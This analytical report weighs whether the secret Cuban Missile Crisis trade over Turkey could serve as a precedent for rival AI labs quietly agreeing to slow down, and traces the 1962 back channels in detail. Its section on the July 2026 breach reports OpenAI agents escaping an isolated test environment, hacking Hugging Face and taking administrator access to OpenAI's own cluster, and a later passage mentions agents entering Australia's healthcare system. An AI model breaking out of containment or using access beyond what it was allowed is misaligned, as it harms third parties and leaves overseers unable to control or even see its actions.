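# The secret concessions of the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent for easing a race between AI labs

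## The 1962 crisis and the race between AI labs

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly placed in Cuba. It lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962 and brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than any other episode of the Cold War. It ended when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly agreed to remove the missiles and President John F. Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba. As a secret part of the settlement, Kennedy also promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

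In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models are competing at a pace that some of their senior staff consider unsafe. Could they ease that competition through secret promises, as Kennedy and Khrushchev eased theirs?

### Thirteen days in October

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba, about ninety miles from Florida. Kennedy learned of the photographs on 16 October and gathered a group of advisers that became known as ExComm (Executive Committee). They argued over an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war under international law. Soviet ships did not try to break through. But the blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, which Soviet crews were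 hurrying to make ready.

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter implying that an American pledge not to invade Cuba would be enough to settle the matter. A second letter arrived the next morning, a Saturday, demanding that the United States also remove its medium-range Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The United States had stationed other Jupiters in Italy. American officials took the new demand as a bad sign. Then a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and the pressure on Kennedy to order an attack grew. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, describes that evening as the most dangerous moment of the crisis.

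Kennedy's formal reply followed the terms of the first letter, under which the missiles would leave Cuba under verification and the United States would not invade. The same evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, gave the Soviet ambassador the promise about Turkey orally. On 28 October Khrushchev publicly announced that the missiles in Cuba would be removed. To the outside world it looked like a Soviet retreat in return for a pledge not to invade. The blockade continued until 20 November.

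Robert Kennedy's meeting with the ambassador used a back channel, a confidential way for rivals to communicate outside their official and public channels. The message about Turkey was a private concession, something of value that one side gives up to a rival on the understanding that outsiders will not learn of it.

### The labs and why none will slow alone

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American ones in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta also competes with them. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as "the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI". Hassabis has since become Google DeepMind's chair, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.

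Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* collected several estimates of the gap. The US government's AI testing center put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at about seven months.

The American labs do not much trust each other either. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff in which Amodei expressed disdain for Altman, after OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

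These companies are in a capability race, in which each lab builds stronger models faster than it thinks safe for fear that others will get ahead. Some of the people building the models have said much the same. As Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

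So why not slow down? The usual answer is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is worth working through, because a good deal depends on whether it is the right description. Take two labs, each of which can either slow or race. Suppose each lab ranks the outcomes like this, with 4 the best:

- It races while the rival slows: 4
- Both slow: 3
- Both race: 2
- It slows while the rival races: 1

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI labs, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing if its rival slows. If its rival races, the lab gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is the better move in both cases, so both labs race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied this description to the labs in the summer of 2026, but the idea is older. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Amanda Askell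 and colleagues, who called the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem", in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting.

Slowing alone scores low partly because a lab that falls behind may lose its customers and investors. A great deal of money is at stake. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. Competition with China adds to the pressure. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause."

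If the ranking above is right, a back channel does very little by itself. A lab that privately promised its rival to slow down would still do better by racing, and the rival would know it. The rival would need a way to check that the promise was kept, or the labs would have to face the same choice repeatedly, so that each could punish a broken promise by speeding up.

But people at the labs often describe a slightly different situation. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement in July asking for help to pace AI development, complaining that no lab could slow down alone. Perhaps many of them would rather slow together than win by racing past a rival that had slowed. Swapping the 4 and the 3 in the list to reflect this turns the problem into what game theorists call an assurance game. Each lab will now slow if it is confident that the other will. Only doubt keeps them both racing,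 so a believable private message could be enough to get them to slow.

Nobody outside the labs can be sure which game they are in. The labs' own statements are weak evidence, since a company that meant to race past a slower rival would have good reason to hide it. There are also more than two players, and each additional one adds a rival whose intentions the others have to guess.

### The July 2026 breach

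In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI caused harm of a kind that the labs had feared but had mostly discussed in the abstract. The company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI ran them on computers that it had tried to cut off from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the agents' activity to an unreleased research model. The agents were stuck on very hard test problems, some of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they got out and looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full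 administrator access to one of its research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, its investigators made the connection on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), written for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quotes a statement in which Altman called it "a significant security incident".

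A lab can't promise a rival very much about its models if it doesn't know what they are doing. A team inside OpenAI had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what had been happening. For some weeks, OpenAI did not know what its own models were doing, whereas Kennedy knew where the Jupiter missiles were when he promised to remove them.

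OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", said the risks extended beyond OpenAI, and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The employees' statement came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety had signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* connected the two events.

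At least some of the shared fear predated the breach. Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI development on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach then gave people at rival companies the same concrete case to worry about, and it seems to have moved Altman in particular, who said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The race continued, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios reported was being heralded as a "generational leap".

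### The argument from 1962

The case for treating the secret half of the 1962 settlement as a precedent for the labs runs in four steps.

1. Rivals fear each other, and the fear pushes each of them into actions that endanger both.
2. A leader who gives something up in public pays for it, because supporters, allies or investors punish the retreat.
3. They cannot punish a concession that they do not know about.
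4. So a confidential channel lets rivals trade concessions that neither could afford to make openly, and the danger falls.

Each step of this argument is at least plausible for Kennedy and Khrushchev, but there is a gap even in their case, because hiding a promise from outsiders does nothing to make the rival believe it. The Soviet government could at least check whether the missiles left Turkey. Anthropic mentioned this difference in its June call for a way to pause, as quoted by Futurism: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos."

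The opening step also means something different between companies than between governments. In 1962 each side feared that the other would attack it. The people who signed the July statement fear AI models, including the ones they are building, and they fear their rivals mostly because competition leaves them too little time to be careful. That might make a deal easier, since Anthropic and OpenAI would both like OpenAI's agents to stay where OpenAI puts them. Or it might make a deal harder, because a company can persuade itself that it has the danger from its own product under control.

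### Who has compared AI with 1962

Many people have compared the AI race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, but nearly all of them were writing about governments. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote for Britain's Channel 4 News in September that "many" were drawing the parallel between the crisis and the race between the United States and China. She was writing after another escape, in which OpenAI agents got into Australia's healthcare system in June. Australia's government had disclosed the intrusion, which OpenAI did not discover until August. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked what would happen if the next such case involved an American agent and a Chinese website. She argued that each government would need a channel to convince the other that nobody had ordered the attack. A few days later, a columnist in Al Bayan began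 with October 1962 and argued for a hotline in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الخط الساخن قبل القواعد* (2026; roughly, "AI: the hotline before the rules").

Others draw different lessons from the crisis. Geopolitechs treats it as a shock that helped push governments toward the nuclear treaties of the 1960s, and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find security flaws, might be a similar shock. A reader replied that the comparison was "a bit exaggerated", because people in 1962 had seen what happened to Hiroshima and no AI disaster has yet had such an effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the crisis in a footnote on military decisions, which cites Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in 1962 that the human officials avoided.

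A post on the forum LessWrong by a user named Mikko gives an AI lab a more direct role. Mikko imagines a Chinese lab making a sudden breakthrough that other countries see as a threat of permanent defeat. He or she argues that the resulting crisis would be harder to calm than the Cuban one, because removing missiles is easier to verify than stopping AI development. Even in this scenario, the lab only sets off the crisis, and governments have to settle it.

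Searches of the web, news and research papers in December 2026 found no one who applies the secret trade over Turkey to competing AI companies. People who write about the labs often make other nuclear comparisons. Gibbons (2026) surveys these in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and finds mostly the wartime bomb project, the Nonproliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. She herself compares the power of Altman and Amodei to a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because they are also individuals whose decisions could harm millions of people. This puts the heads of labs in Kennedy's position, but she focuses on how much power they hold and says little about what they might offer each other.

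The nearest thing to a forerunner is a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, hosted in 2023. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) examines which Cold War tools for reducing mistrust between states would suit AI. The group that wrote it included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their list includes crisis hotlines and sharing information about accidents, but nothing that would limit how fast anyone builds AI. They thought that labs as well as governments could use such measures, and suggested that some of the sharing could be as simple as an informal meeting between companies. They also noted that a hotline is only useful if somebody answers, which China's military declined to do when the US defense secretary called about a spy balloon in February 2023.

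## Who carried the private messages in October 1962

Washington and Moscow had no direct line in 1962 (the hotline came a year later), so people had to carry private messages between them. The messages took four routes: a Soviet intelligence officer whom Robert Kennedy knew, letters between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, a television reporter who had lunch with the KGB's man in Washington, and, at the end, Robert Kennedy's own talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. All four went wrong at least once, and the route through the intelligence officer went so badly wrong that the Kennedys would probably have been better off without it.

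### Georgi Bolshakov

The Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume VI, Kennedy-Khrushchev Exchanges* lists Bolshakov's official posts as editor of the magazine *USSR* and counselor at the Soviet embassy. He also worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. On 9 May 1961 he and Robert Kennedy met on a park bench near the Justice Department. Bolshakov later recalled Kennedy saying he thought the people around Khrushchev "wouldn't mind getting truthful firsthand information from you". The two met dozens of times over the next year and a half, according to *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), an op-ed by the journalist Evan Thomas reposted on Hot Air.

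Khrushchev received him in the summer of 1962 and gave him an oral message for the president. But that summer and early autumn he passed false assurances to the Kennedys that Khrushchev would not send offensive weapons to Cuba, or do anything disruptive before the Congressional elections in November, according to an editorial note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962). By mid-October the president had photographs of the missile sites.

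Bolshakov may not have known that he was passing on a lie, but the Kennedys still concluded that Moscow had used him to mislead them. Governments expect some lying in each other's public statements but candor in a back channel, so a lie told there does more damage. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962* (1962), Kennedy complained of "most explicit assurances" that he had received "both publicly and privately". Robert Kennedy was still angry when he began meeting Dobrynin during the crisis, and he talked so persistently about "deception" that the ambassador remarked on it in a cable.

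The channel then misled the Soviets. On 23 October, the day after the president's television speech, Robert Kennedy sent two journalists to see Bolshakov instead of going himself: Frank Holeman of the New York *Daily News* and the columnist Charles Bartlett. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that both had suggested trading the Jupiters in Turkey for the missiles in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that the president had not authorized any such offer. The day before, he had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he would negotiate over the Jupiters only after the Soviets had agreed to take their missiles out of Cuba. On the evening of the 23rd, in a conversation the president secretly recorded, Robert Kennedy described the day's contacts to him without mentioning a trade. The journalists may have garbled the idea of a Soviet agreement first and talks about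 the Jupiters later, or Bolshakov may have misunderstood them, but Moscow received what looked like an offer from the president's brother.

The channel came to a public and rather ugly end. On 5 November the columnist Joseph Alsop published an article in the *Washington Post*, "The Soviet Plan for Deception", which described Bolshakov's summer message without naming him. Dobrynin noticed that it contained details that only Robert Kennedy knew in Washington, and told Moscow that Kennedy must have approved or ordered the article. Nine days earlier, Robert Kennedy had asked Dobrynin to keep a much bigger secret, the concession on Turkey.

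### Letters between the leaders

Khrushchev began the private correspondence in September 1961 with a letter from his dacha near the Black Sea. He wrote that Kennedy could treat the letter as if it "did not exist" if he disagreed with it, and said he would not use the correspondence in his own public statements. He added that one could write "without a backward glance at the press" only in confidence. Gateway to Russia's *How Kennedy & Khrushchev’s secret correspondence saved the world from a nuclear catastrophe* quotes the passage. The Department of State's *List of Sources* calls the series the "so-called Pen Pal correspondence".

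Khrushchev's letters clearly stated his own position, but in the first days of the crisis he and Kennedy used their letters mainly to quarrel. "You are not appealing to reason; you want to intimidate us," Khrushchev wrote on 24 October, in *Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy*. Two days later he remarked that more exchanges of this sort, even secret ones, would hardly add anything.

He made that remark at the start of the letter that began to settle the crisis. The letter is long and emotional, and in it Khrushchev compares the two leaders to men pulling on a rope with "the knot of war" tied in it. The proposal takes up only a few lines. The Soviet Union would declare that its ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, and the United States would declare that it would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who might. Soviet "military specialists" would then no longer be needed on the island. Khrushchev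 hinted that the question of armaments would look different once the threat to Cuba had gone, but he did not offer to remove the missiles.

The letter also took more than eleven hours to reach Washington in full. A messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October, which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The State Department received the first section at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m., according to its *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*.

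### The reporter and the KGB station chief

While the letter was on its way, Washington received what looked like a clearer version of the same offer. John Scali, an ABC News correspondent, had been meeting on and off for more than a year with a Soviet embassy counselor named Alexander Fomin, and had told the FBI about the meetings from the start. Fomin was really Alexander Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington.

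Scali and Feklisov had lunch at the Occidental Restaurant on 26 October. According to *Memorandum From ABC Correspondent John Scali*, which went to the State Department, Feklisov urgently asked for the lunch and suggested a settlement. The Soviet Union would remove its bases under United Nations supervision, and Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, would promise never to accept offensive weapons again. In return, the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Feklisov also gave Scali his home telephone number so that Scali could call him that night.

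Rusk regarded this as the first concrete Soviet offer and sent Scali back with an answer. Scali met Feklisov at the Statler Hotel at about 7:30 that evening and told him that the American government saw "real possibilities" in the idea and that time was very short. Feklisov asked several times whether the message really came from the highest level of that government.

Feklisov told Moscow nearly the opposite story. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Intelligence Report on Meeting with Scali and American Proposal* (1962), Scali warns at lunch that American troops will land in Cuba within 48 hours, and wonders aloud why Castro does not offer to give up the missiles in return for a guarantee. That evening Scali returns with a formal American proposal. The two versions also differ on a possible secret concession. Feklisov had suggested that American forces should also leave the southern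 United States, where they threatened Cuba. In the Soviet report, Scali replies that the president could secretly pledge to withdraw them. In *Using KGB Documents*, the historians Fursenko and Naftali write that the idea went beyond Scali's instructions, and he demurred.

Fursenko and Naftali conclude that the KGB files strongly suggest the offer did not come from the Soviet government. In his cable, Feklisov had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which would have been unnecessary if Moscow had chosen Scali as a channel. It is much harder to tell whether Feklisov improvised the terms himself. In his memoirs he denies that the two discussed a settlement at lunch, but his own cable contradicts this. A child of Feklisov's, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, says that Scali presented the American terms, but gives times for their meetings that do not match the American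 ones. Fursenko and Naftali suspect that the two men were frightened and fell back on a formula that U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, had been suggesting since 24 October, which would explain how each could remember hearing it from the other.

Officials in Moscow knew nothing about this yet. Feklisov did not send his cable until around midnight, and he and Dobrynin still disagreed about the reason at a conference in 1994. Feklisov said he had been waiting for the ambassador's signature, but Dobrynin said a KGB cable didn't need one. The cable arrived at 2:20 p.m. Moscow time on 27 October. Deciphering and summarizing it took about an hour, and then it sat in the KGB chairman's office for another four. By the time the Foreign Ministry had a copy, Khrushchev had written both of his letters.

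Kennedy was cautious at first. On the telephone that Friday evening, he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about some Russian conversations that were "rather unofficial and unreliable". Then a letter arrived from Khrushchev himself, but it contained almost no terms. Scali's report supplied terms, though as it turned out Khrushchev had not authorized them. ExComm read the two together and saw an acceptable Soviet offer. Fursenko and Naftali write that Kennedy was now convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. He was wrong, but by luck the mistake led him toward a settlement that Khrushchev would accept.

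### Two letters that did not match

ExComm met at ten the next morning, and during the meeting Kennedy began reading out a new Soviet message as it came in. Moscow radio had broadcast it just as a copy reached the embassy. Khrushchev now offered plainly to remove from Cuba the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, but he wanted the United States to remove its "analogous means" from Turkey. UN inspectors would check both withdrawals, and the Soviet Union would promise not to invade Turkey and the United States not to invade Cuba. He wanted all of this done within a month.

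Khrushchev was now asking for more than he had the night before. His offer was also better in a way, since in the private letter he had not committed himself to removing the missiles or accepting inspectors. CIA analysts pointed out the same day that the second letter still contained "substantial Soviet concessions".

Nobody in the room knew why the terms had changed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wondered if hard-liners in Moscow had published their preferred demands to wreck Khrushchev's private offer. The CIA's analysts thought it more likely that Soviet leaders had come to expect an American attack and wanted public pressure to head it off. The American Interest puts much of the blame on the back channel, arguing that Bolshakov's report of 23 October and a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann suggesting the same trade probably did a lot to persuade Khrushchev to ask for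 the Jupiters' removal. Some Soviet testimony supports the claim about Lippmann. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, told the Cubans in November that Moscow had not thought about the bases in Turkey until Lippmann brought them up. But Mikoyan was talking to Castro, who found the idea of a trade repugnant, so he had good reason to blame an American for it. The trade was also a fairly obvious idea. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had predicted on 26 October that the Soviets would ask for it. Bolshakov's report may have mattered more as a sign to Khrushchev that the Americans would agree than as the source of the idea.

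The broadcast was fast, but it made the request much harder to grant. Kennedy complained that the Russians had made their proposal "in the most difficult possible way", because he could no longer talk privately to the Turks about missiles he had long considered obsolete. The Turkish government rejected the idea in a press statement the same morning. But Kennedy also expected the offer to win wide support, and thought the United States would be in a bad position if it seemed to attack Cuba to keep "useless missiles in Turkey".

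ExComm considered publishing the private letter to embarrass Khrushchev. Bundy suggested telling him privately that the public terms were impossible but that the private ones were under study. In New York, Stevenson and his colleagues showed the private letter to U Thant less than fifteen hours after its last section had arrived in Washington. Khrushchev's rule was that such a letter could be treated as if it did not exist, but U.S. officials disregarded the rule within a day because the letter was useful to them.

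By the afternoon the argument had moved to the wording of a reply. Kennedy doubted that he could leave Turkey out. He predicted that Khrushchev would only write back to ask for it, and that the Americans would lose a day while more missiles became operational. Kennedy's letter set out the "key elements" of Khrushchev's first proposal as Kennedy read them. These included removing the missiles under UN supervision, though Khrushchev had not written this in that letter. Kennedy responded to the second letter only by saying that a settlement over Cuba would make it possible to work toward a wider arrangement on "other armaments".

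President Kennedy answered both letters. He gave the press his reply to the first, which was private, and sent his brother Robert to answer the second, public letter in private. But a story soon spread that Robert had resolved the crisis by suggesting that the Americans answer the first letter and ignore the second. This legend is called the "Trollope ploy", after the heroine in Anthony Trollope's fiction who mistakes a casual gesture for a marriage proposal. History News Network traces it to an article that Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett (the same Bartlett who had gone to see Bolshakov) wrote within two weeks of the crisis, using leaks from the Kennedys.

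### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy first saw the ambassador about the crisis on 23 October, at the president's request, and did not mention the Jupiters. Their early meetings sometimes turned into shouting matches, according to the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints.

On 27 October, Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and met him at the Justice Department half an hour later. He warned Dobrynin that the United States would have to make decisions within a day, and told him what the president was willing to do about Turkey. Kennedy's authority was not in doubt, since he had come from a meeting with the president and went straight back to him afterward. He also gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. Dobrynin was a credible channel to Khrushchev, too. In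 the June 1962 *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, the president was glad to hear that the new ambassador "has your confidence in unusual measure".

The American Interest objects that this was the front channel, not a back one, and that the back channels of 1962 offer "more warnings than encouragement". Dobrynin was the accredited ambassador, and much of what he heard that evening was also in a letter that the White House released to the press. But the part about Turkey bypassed NATO, the Turkish government and most of ExComm, so this report treats it as a back-channel message.

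Even this channel had its failures. Dobrynin's report reached Moscow after Khrushchev had told his colleagues that he meant to give way, so it hurried his decision but did not cause it. The message also changed as people repeated it. In Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy mentions almost in passing that some generals were "itching for a fight". In Khrushchev's memoirs, this has become a fear that the army might overthrow the president. Khrushchev used the radio again to accept the public terms on 28 October. Kennedy answered at once, writing in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he was doing so "even though the official text has not yet reached me".

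### What made a messenger useful

A private channel needed, above all, access to the leader at both ends. Scali's report reached Rusk within hours, but Feklisov's was held up in Moscow. For a day the Americans believed they were talking to Khrushchev through Feklisov, when Khrushchev had not seen Feklisov's cables.

It is safer to try out an idea through a messenger whom both sides can disown, because the sender can deny having made an offer that is rejected. Reporters and magazine editors are well suited to this. But the easier a messenger is to disown, the harder it is to know whether anyone sent him. Rival AI labs would face the same problem. A researcher with a friend at the other company is easy to disown but may be speaking only for himself, whereas a chief executive plainly speaks for the company and can't pretend otherwise. The Kennedys got around this on 27 October by sending Robert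 Kennedy, who as the president's brother clearly spoke for him. He delivered the promise about Turkey aloud, and they left it out of the letter so that they could deny it.

Bolshakov did not meet the condition of a record of accuracy, but Dobrynin's record was not clean either. Robert Kennedy told him on 27 October that "Mr. Khrushchev and he had misled us" about the missiles. The Kennedys still dropped Bolshakov and kept Dobrynin. Part of the reason may be that Bolshakov had little to offer except candor, while an ambassador at least conveys what his government wants to say, true or not. It also helped that the important message on 27 October was going from Washington to Moscow. The Kennedys needed Dobrynin to write down what Robert Kennedy said and send it home, and they did not have to believe anything he told them that night.

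## The missile trade of 27 October 1962, step by step

### The meeting in the president's office

Early on the evening of 27 October, after ExComm's afternoon session, President Kennedy took a few advisers into his office to settle what his brother would tell Dobrynin. Rusk suggested adding the promise about Turkey orally, and the others agreed.

The National Security Archive reprints the recollections of three men who were there, who disagree about who else attended. Bundy, writing in 1988, listed nine people: the two Kennedys, Rusk, Bundy himself, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, George Ball of the State Department, the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson, and the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. Sorensen remembered six people and Rusk five. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that evening that only two or three people in Washington knew besides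 himself and the president, and three days later he named just Rusk and Thompson, but seven others knew if Bundy's list is right.

Bundy recalled that they agreed at once to tell nobody outside the room, because even some of their closest colleagues might think a private assurance betrayed Turkey. Any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". Back in his office, Rusk telephoned Robert Kennedy to stress that Kennedy should pass the news on only as information, not as a public pledge. Kennedy answered that Dobrynin was sitting with him and had already heard it.

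The president had reason to keep the group small. The historian Barton Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes an afternoon session in which most of ExComm seemed to be drifting toward a plan to disarm the Jupiters, tell the Soviets, and then attack Cuba anyway. He relies on a draft message to NATO and an interview with one official, and both Bundy and Sorensen later denied knowing of such a plan. But the minutes show that as people lingered afterward, Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why they would not accept the Soviet trade if they were prepared to give up the missiles in Turkey. The president was about to make a very similar trade, and he did not tell Johnson, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023).

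When ExComm met again at nine that evening, Robert Kennedy had returned from seeing Dobrynin. He summed up the strategy as waiting one more day to decide whether to accept the missile trade. Most of the people listening did not know that he had just offered a version of it. The same night, the American ambassador to NATO received instructions not to hint at "any readiness" to meet the Soviet demand.

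### What Dobrynin heard

Dobrynin reported the conversation within hours in his *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). By his account, Kennedy began by warning that the military wanted permission to return fire after the loss of the U-2. Kennedy said the flights had to continue because Washington had no other way to get information about the missile sites quickly, but if American planes started shooting back, they would set off a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. He said the government was determined to get rid of the missile bases and, in the extreme case, would bomb them.

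Kennedy then said that the Soviet government would "undoubtedly respond with the same against us, somewhere in Europe", and that millions of Americans and Russians would die. Lebow and Stein point out that this made the threat of an American attack less believable, since Kennedy was admitting how much his own side would suffer. They think he was asking for Soviet help in avoiding a war as well as applying pressure.

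He then set out the public terms in the president's letter and said that the United States would also lift the blockade. The letter went to the embassy in Moscow at 8:05 p.m., twenty minutes after the meeting was due to begin, according to the heading of Kennedy's *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962).

Turkey came up only when Dobrynin asked about it. Kennedy replied that if this was the only obstacle to a settlement, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but he could not discuss it in public. The NATO Council had formally approved the missile bases, and if the president announced on his own that he was withdrawing them, it would "seriously tear apart NATO". Kennedy said that under NATO's procedures, removing them would take at least four to five months. He wanted any further discussion of Turkey to go through him and Dobrynin.

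He asked for a clear answer in principle by the next day, a Sunday, not a long discussion. He called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". Dobrynin said it was good the Americans understood that his government would not accept an ultimatum. Lebow and Stein find this exchange extraordinary because both men agreed on a polite name for what was in effect an ultimatum.

Khrushchev had a day to answer and was supposed to disable his missiles promptly, while Kennedy had until the spring to remove his. So Khrushchev would have to carry out most of his side of the bargain first, relying on a promise he could not mention in public.

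### An exchange or a hedged promise?

Robert Kennedy gave his own account in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), dated 30 October, three days after the meeting. He writes that when Dobrynin raised Turkey, he answered that "there could be no quid pro quo", that NATO would have to decide, and that it could not possibly take such a step while the Soviet Union was threatening it. In a sentence that somebody crossed out by hand, Kennedy then writes that he told Dobrynin he was sure these matters could be resolved satisfactorily if some time passed, and that he mentioned four or five months, on Rusk's instructions.

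The rest of the memorandum is harsher than Dobrynin's cable. Kennedy demands a commitment by the next day to remove the bases, and says that if the Soviets do not remove them, "we would remove them". He also offers less, because the American promise not to permit an invasion depends on Castro and the Communists ending their subversion elsewhere in Latin America, a condition missing from the cable.

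Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Dobrynin might have made the offer sound firmer than it was, but his superiors would act on his report within a day, and he would have been in serious trouble if he had invented a concession. Kennedy wrote his account the day he returned a Soviet letter about the deal to Dobrynin, and he had good reason to leave a version in the files in which there was no deal. The crossed-out sentence is the best evidence for Dobrynin's account, because it gives the same four or five months.

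Dobrynin's cable was still secret in 1980, so Bernstein relied on Robert Kennedy's memoir and the memorandum as quoted in a biography. He concluded that the president "privately offered a hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters at some future time. He thought this left Khrushchev in a poor position, because Khrushchev would have to count on NATO's approval and on a Turkish government that had already objected to losing the missiles, and because a secret concession could not save him from public humiliation. The crossed-out sentence, as Bernstein quotes it, lacks the words about four or five months, which makes the promise look looser.

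The cable makes the promise look firmer than Bernstein thought. In it, Robert Kennedy says the president is willing to remove the Jupiters, and he presents NATO's procedures as the reason this will take months rather than as a way out. But he never explicitly tells Dobrynin that the Jupiters will go if the missiles in Cuba go. He says only that the president "is ready to come to agree on that question". However, Sorensen admitted in 1989 that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had edited this out of the published memoir.

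Rusk said in his memoirs that the missiles were coming out anyway, and Robert Kennedy wrote that his brother had ordered their removal some time before the crisis. If so, the promise would have done little more than tell the Soviets about an existing decision. Bernstein's documents do not support this claim. They show that President Kennedy's own administration installed the missiles in Turkey, under an agreement made by President Eisenhower. In August 1962 President Kennedy asked the Defense Department what could be done to get them out, but Bernstein found no sign that anyone acted on the request in the next seven weeks. The administration wanted to remove the missiles but had no plan and no Turkish consent, so the date Robert Kennedy gave the Soviets was new.

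The fifteen missiles in Turkey had little military value. They were inaccurate and slow to fire, and their skins were so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable one. Because a Soviet attack would probably destroy them on the ground, they were useful mainly for striking first. Turkish leaders wanted them partly for prestige.

This was in substance an exchange, and the Americans objected mainly to calling it a deal. Even in their accounts, the United States would remove the Jupiters only after the Soviets had dealt with the missiles in Cuba. Bundy called the message a unilateral assurance, but he also remembered that it would lapse if the Soviets talked about it. An assurance with that condition is at least a bargain over secrecy, though neither Dobrynin nor Robert Kennedy mentions the condition in his account of the meeting.

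On the same day, according to Bernstein, the State Department official Edward Martin told American diplomats in Latin America that the United States could drop its public promise not to invade Cuba if the country's violations of "accepted norms" became flagrant.

### The letter that Robert Kennedy gave back

On 28 October Khrushchev accepted the public terms over the radio without mentioning Turkey. When Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy the official response, Kennedy asked again that the deal on Turkey be kept strictly secret, especially from reporters. He said that even Pierre Salinger, the president's press secretary, did not know about it. In his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962), Dobrynin calls the deal "the agreement with Turkey", although Turkey had not agreed to it.

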